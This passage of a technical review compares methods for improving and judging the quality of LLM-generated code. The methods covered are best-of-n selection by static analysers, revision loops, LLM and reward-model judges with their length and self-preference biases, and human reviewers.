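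With only one call, asking for good code raised the number of maintainability issues by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines on all four models, and the programs were 9% to 14% longer. Combining the instruction with best-of-4 gave the better result in the table, but best-of-4 without the instruction had even fewer issues.

### What best-of-n gained

Kadam's main finding is that best-of-n did as well as or better than most other techniques on measures that its ranking didn't use. The following table counts his comparisons between best-of-4 and five techniques: instructions, planning, self-critique, a reviewer model and retrieving examples. He tested four models, so each measure has 20 comparisons. BaxBench tests the security of generated web applications by attacking them.

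| Measure | Best-of-4 clearly better | No clear difference | Best-of-4 clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Complexity | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Judge's score | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| CWEval | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| BaxBench | 11 | 9 | 0 |

The judge rated best-of-4 highest, and it also did best on the security tests, but it did slightly worse than the other techniques on Cognitive Complexity. Human raters couldn't separate the techniques. They scored the others within 0.19 points of best-of-4 on a five-point scale, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.26.

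Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model, each in its original configuration. Of these, 51 beat a single answer on every measure of their target. But only one clearly beat best-of-n on the main measure of its target, when chance alone would produce about two such wins, and 22 did clearly worse. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 had fewer findings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n, but only six produced more programs that both worked and were secure.

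### Why a weak metric is safer as a selector

Programs with fewer maintainability issues tended to be better, but using the loop to remove issues didn't noticeably improve the code. Kadam rated 440 programs himself, and his ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues, which by the usual standards makes the count an excellent predictor of human judgment. The loop's code had roughly half as many issues per 1,000 lines as best-of-4's, but people rated it 0.14 points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

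In best-of-n, the model writes every candidate without seeing the analyser's output, so a warning can still be a sign of a carelessly written program, much as it is in the studies of human code. Once the model has seen the warning and edited the line, the absence of that warning is much weaker evidence about the rest of the program.

Selection also limits how much a bad metric can hurt. Suppose the metric and real quality follow bell curves among answers to the same prompt, with a correlation of r. The highest-scoring of n answers is then better than average by

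expected gain = r × dₙ standard deviations of quality

where dₙ is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. A weak correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.21 standard deviations with four answers and 0.35 with 16, and a correlation of −0.2 gives equal losses. The correlation has to hold within a task, which is where van der Meulen and Revilla found no link between the older complexity metrics and correctness. Counts of specific faults may do better, but no one can assume this without checking.

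A flawed metric can also mislead best-of-n selection. On both Gemma models, drawing more answers continued to reduce maintainability issues but lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+. The larger model's performance on CWEval also fell beyond four answers. With more candidates, the ranking has more chances to pick a program that passes the example tests and looks clean but is wrong.

Kadam's experiment doesn't show how much the analysers contributed to best-of-n's success. The ranking first removes programs that fail the example tests, which could explain some of the gains on CWEval and BaxBench, since both require working code. Best-of-4's programs were also 2% to 13% shorter than single answers, as one would expect from a ranking that favours low totals. None of the ten techniques selects by tests alone or picks the shortest program that passes. Adding these two baselines would show whether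 the analysers improve selection beyond what tests and program length can achieve.

### Limits of the re-evaluation

Kadam, the review's only author, used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen most of the literature and extract the data, and reviewed its decisions. An engineer from Kadam's company independently checked a sample and disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded directions of effect, so the review's percentages are approximate. Kadam couldn't obtain 687 of the 1,777 reports he looked for, and most of the included studies were preprints.

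The bigger limitation for maintainability is that nobody tried to change the programs, so the comparison depends on Cognitive Complexity, judges' scores and a sample of human ratings. Cognitive Complexity predicts understanding no better overall than a line count. Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models under test, although a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, broadly agreed with it. Kadam and his colleagues did the human ratings themselves. A loop might therefore reduce later maintenance in a way these measures missed. A test that requires a later change to the programs could reveal this.

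The maintainability scores also include programs that fail their tests, and most of the tasks were single Python functions. The budgets match calls rather than tokens. Loops often stopped early, using about 60% of their calls on average, so they sometimes used less compute than best-of-n. Even so, the same pattern appeared on every model, so the results are good evidence against adopting a quality technique just because it beats a single answer.

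### Language models as readability judges

A language model can judge things that static metrics ignore, such as whether a function's name matches what it does. But its scores may not agree with people's, or may reflect little more than length. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate 656 snippets that people had already rated. The snippets were in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. For Java, they also tested the readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues, which uses static and word-based features.

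| | Java | Python | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of language models with people | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Correlation of Scalabrino's model with people | 0.31 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Called readable by language models | 68% | 71% | 49% |
| Called readable by people | 49% | 55% | 16% |

People also disagree with each other. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) reports that one person's ratings usually have a correlation of about 0.5 with the average. The language models' correlation was half that in Java and close to zero in the other languages. Scalabrino's model may have had an advantage because some of the Java snippets came from the dataset that Scalabrino's team built for readability research.

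These results are out of date for current judges. Six of the ten models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the larger ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. In Kadam's study, scores from Claude Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.79 with Kadam's own ratings, compared with 0.66 for a second human rater's scores. Some of the improvement may come from the study design, because the sample mixes programs from strong and weak models, which are easier to tell apart than programs of similar quality, and the raters worked from a detailed scale.

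Neither correlation shows how well a judge works among programs of equal length. Kadam corrected his judge's scores for length, but people's ratings also depend on length. Ouédraogo and colleagues told the models in some prompts to consider length and nesting, so those scores reflected size by design. *From Metrics to Models* (2026), a summary of the same project, reports that these prompts raised the share of explanations that mentioned a test's structure from 15% to 94%, but made the scores more variable. A judge can therefore give a more complete explanation without giving a more accurate score. Researchers could separate judgment from length by calculating a partial correlation between the judge's scores and people's, controlling for lines of code, as they do for other metrics.

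Judges also have biases that static metrics don't. Kadam's review describes studies in which judges favoured longer answers, their own output, or whichever answer came first. In one study, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments. Changing the score is clearly an error when the judge is assessing correctness. When it is assessing readability, a better name should raise the score, but a comment that adds no information should not.

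In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), the scores varied between repeated runs in about 9% to 15% of cases. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share.

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for LLM judges on generated code. Large models agreed with human scores about as well as conventional measures did, without needing a reference answer. The conventional measures score a program by comparing it with a reference answer, so the study doesn't show how LLM judges compare with static code metrics.

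A more direct way to test a judge is to damage code deliberately and check whether the score falls. *Back to the Future* (2026) sets up such a test for a new readability model, using Java and Python code altered to be less readable, alongside 1,100 snippets that people have rated. Both versions of the code do the same job, so the task's difficulty can't explain a difference in score, and neither can length if the edits keep the number of lines the same.

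### Reward models trained on preferences

A reward model is a language model trained to score answers, usually from pairs in which one answer is better. In *Themis* (2026), Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš built reward models for code with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each can score a program on any combination of correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. They trained the models on data that include more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and measures how often a model gives the better program the higher score. Existing reward models did poorly on qualities other than correctness.

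Paul and colleagues took many of the pairs from merged GitHub changes, pairing the code before each change with the code after it. The two versions do nearly the same job, so these pairs are closer to what best-of-n needs than the data in most validation studies of static metrics. They also reflect real decisions by developers, who may have improved a name or simplified an awkward condition.

Merged changes are still an imperfect record of quality. Pantiuchina and colleagues found that standard metrics improved in only a minority of the classes that developers had set out to improve. The metrics may not have captured real improvements, in which case a reward model could learn aspects of quality that they can't measure. But developers can also be wrong about whether a change helped, and a merged change doesn't show that later maintenance became easier.

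Length could also make such a model look better than it is. Trautsch and colleagues found that developers' improvements tend to remove lines. If the shorter program is better in most maintainability pairs, a rule that always picks the shorter program would be right most of the time. To interpret a high accuracy, researchers would then need to compare it with this rule's accuracy and report it separately for pairs of nearly equal length.

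### Rubrics and reviewers

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, uses a rubric to assess changes to whole projects. A submission must first meet functional requirements. A language model then grades it on readability, documentation, modularity and how well it follows the request. Specific questions limit what the grader can reward, but it can still give higher grades to submissions that merely look thorough, such as those with long documentation.

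For FrontierCode, Kadam partly checked the effect of length by having his length-corrected judge rescore a third of the submissions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.86, so length probably doesn't determine most of the ranking. But both sets came from language models, which may share other biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with the projects' maintainers.

Reviewers deciding whether to merge a change can consider things that neither an analyser nor a short rubric covers, such as whether the change fits the project's design, and their decisions often differ from the analyser's result. In a user study of CORE, a tool that revises code until CodeQL reports no problem, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed. Blyth and colleagues report that CORE also uses GPT-4 to rank its candidate fixes, which reduced false positives by about a quarter.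 A language model can therefore catch some fixes that pass the analyser but that a developer would reject.

A reviewer's approval doesn't necessarily mean that code will be easy to maintain, though. A reviewer may reject good code because the project doesn't need it, or approve a small patch because it is quick to read. Large changes also give reviewers more to object to. A comparison of merge rates should therefore control for the size of the change and use requests of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a model could appear to write better code because it attempts less.
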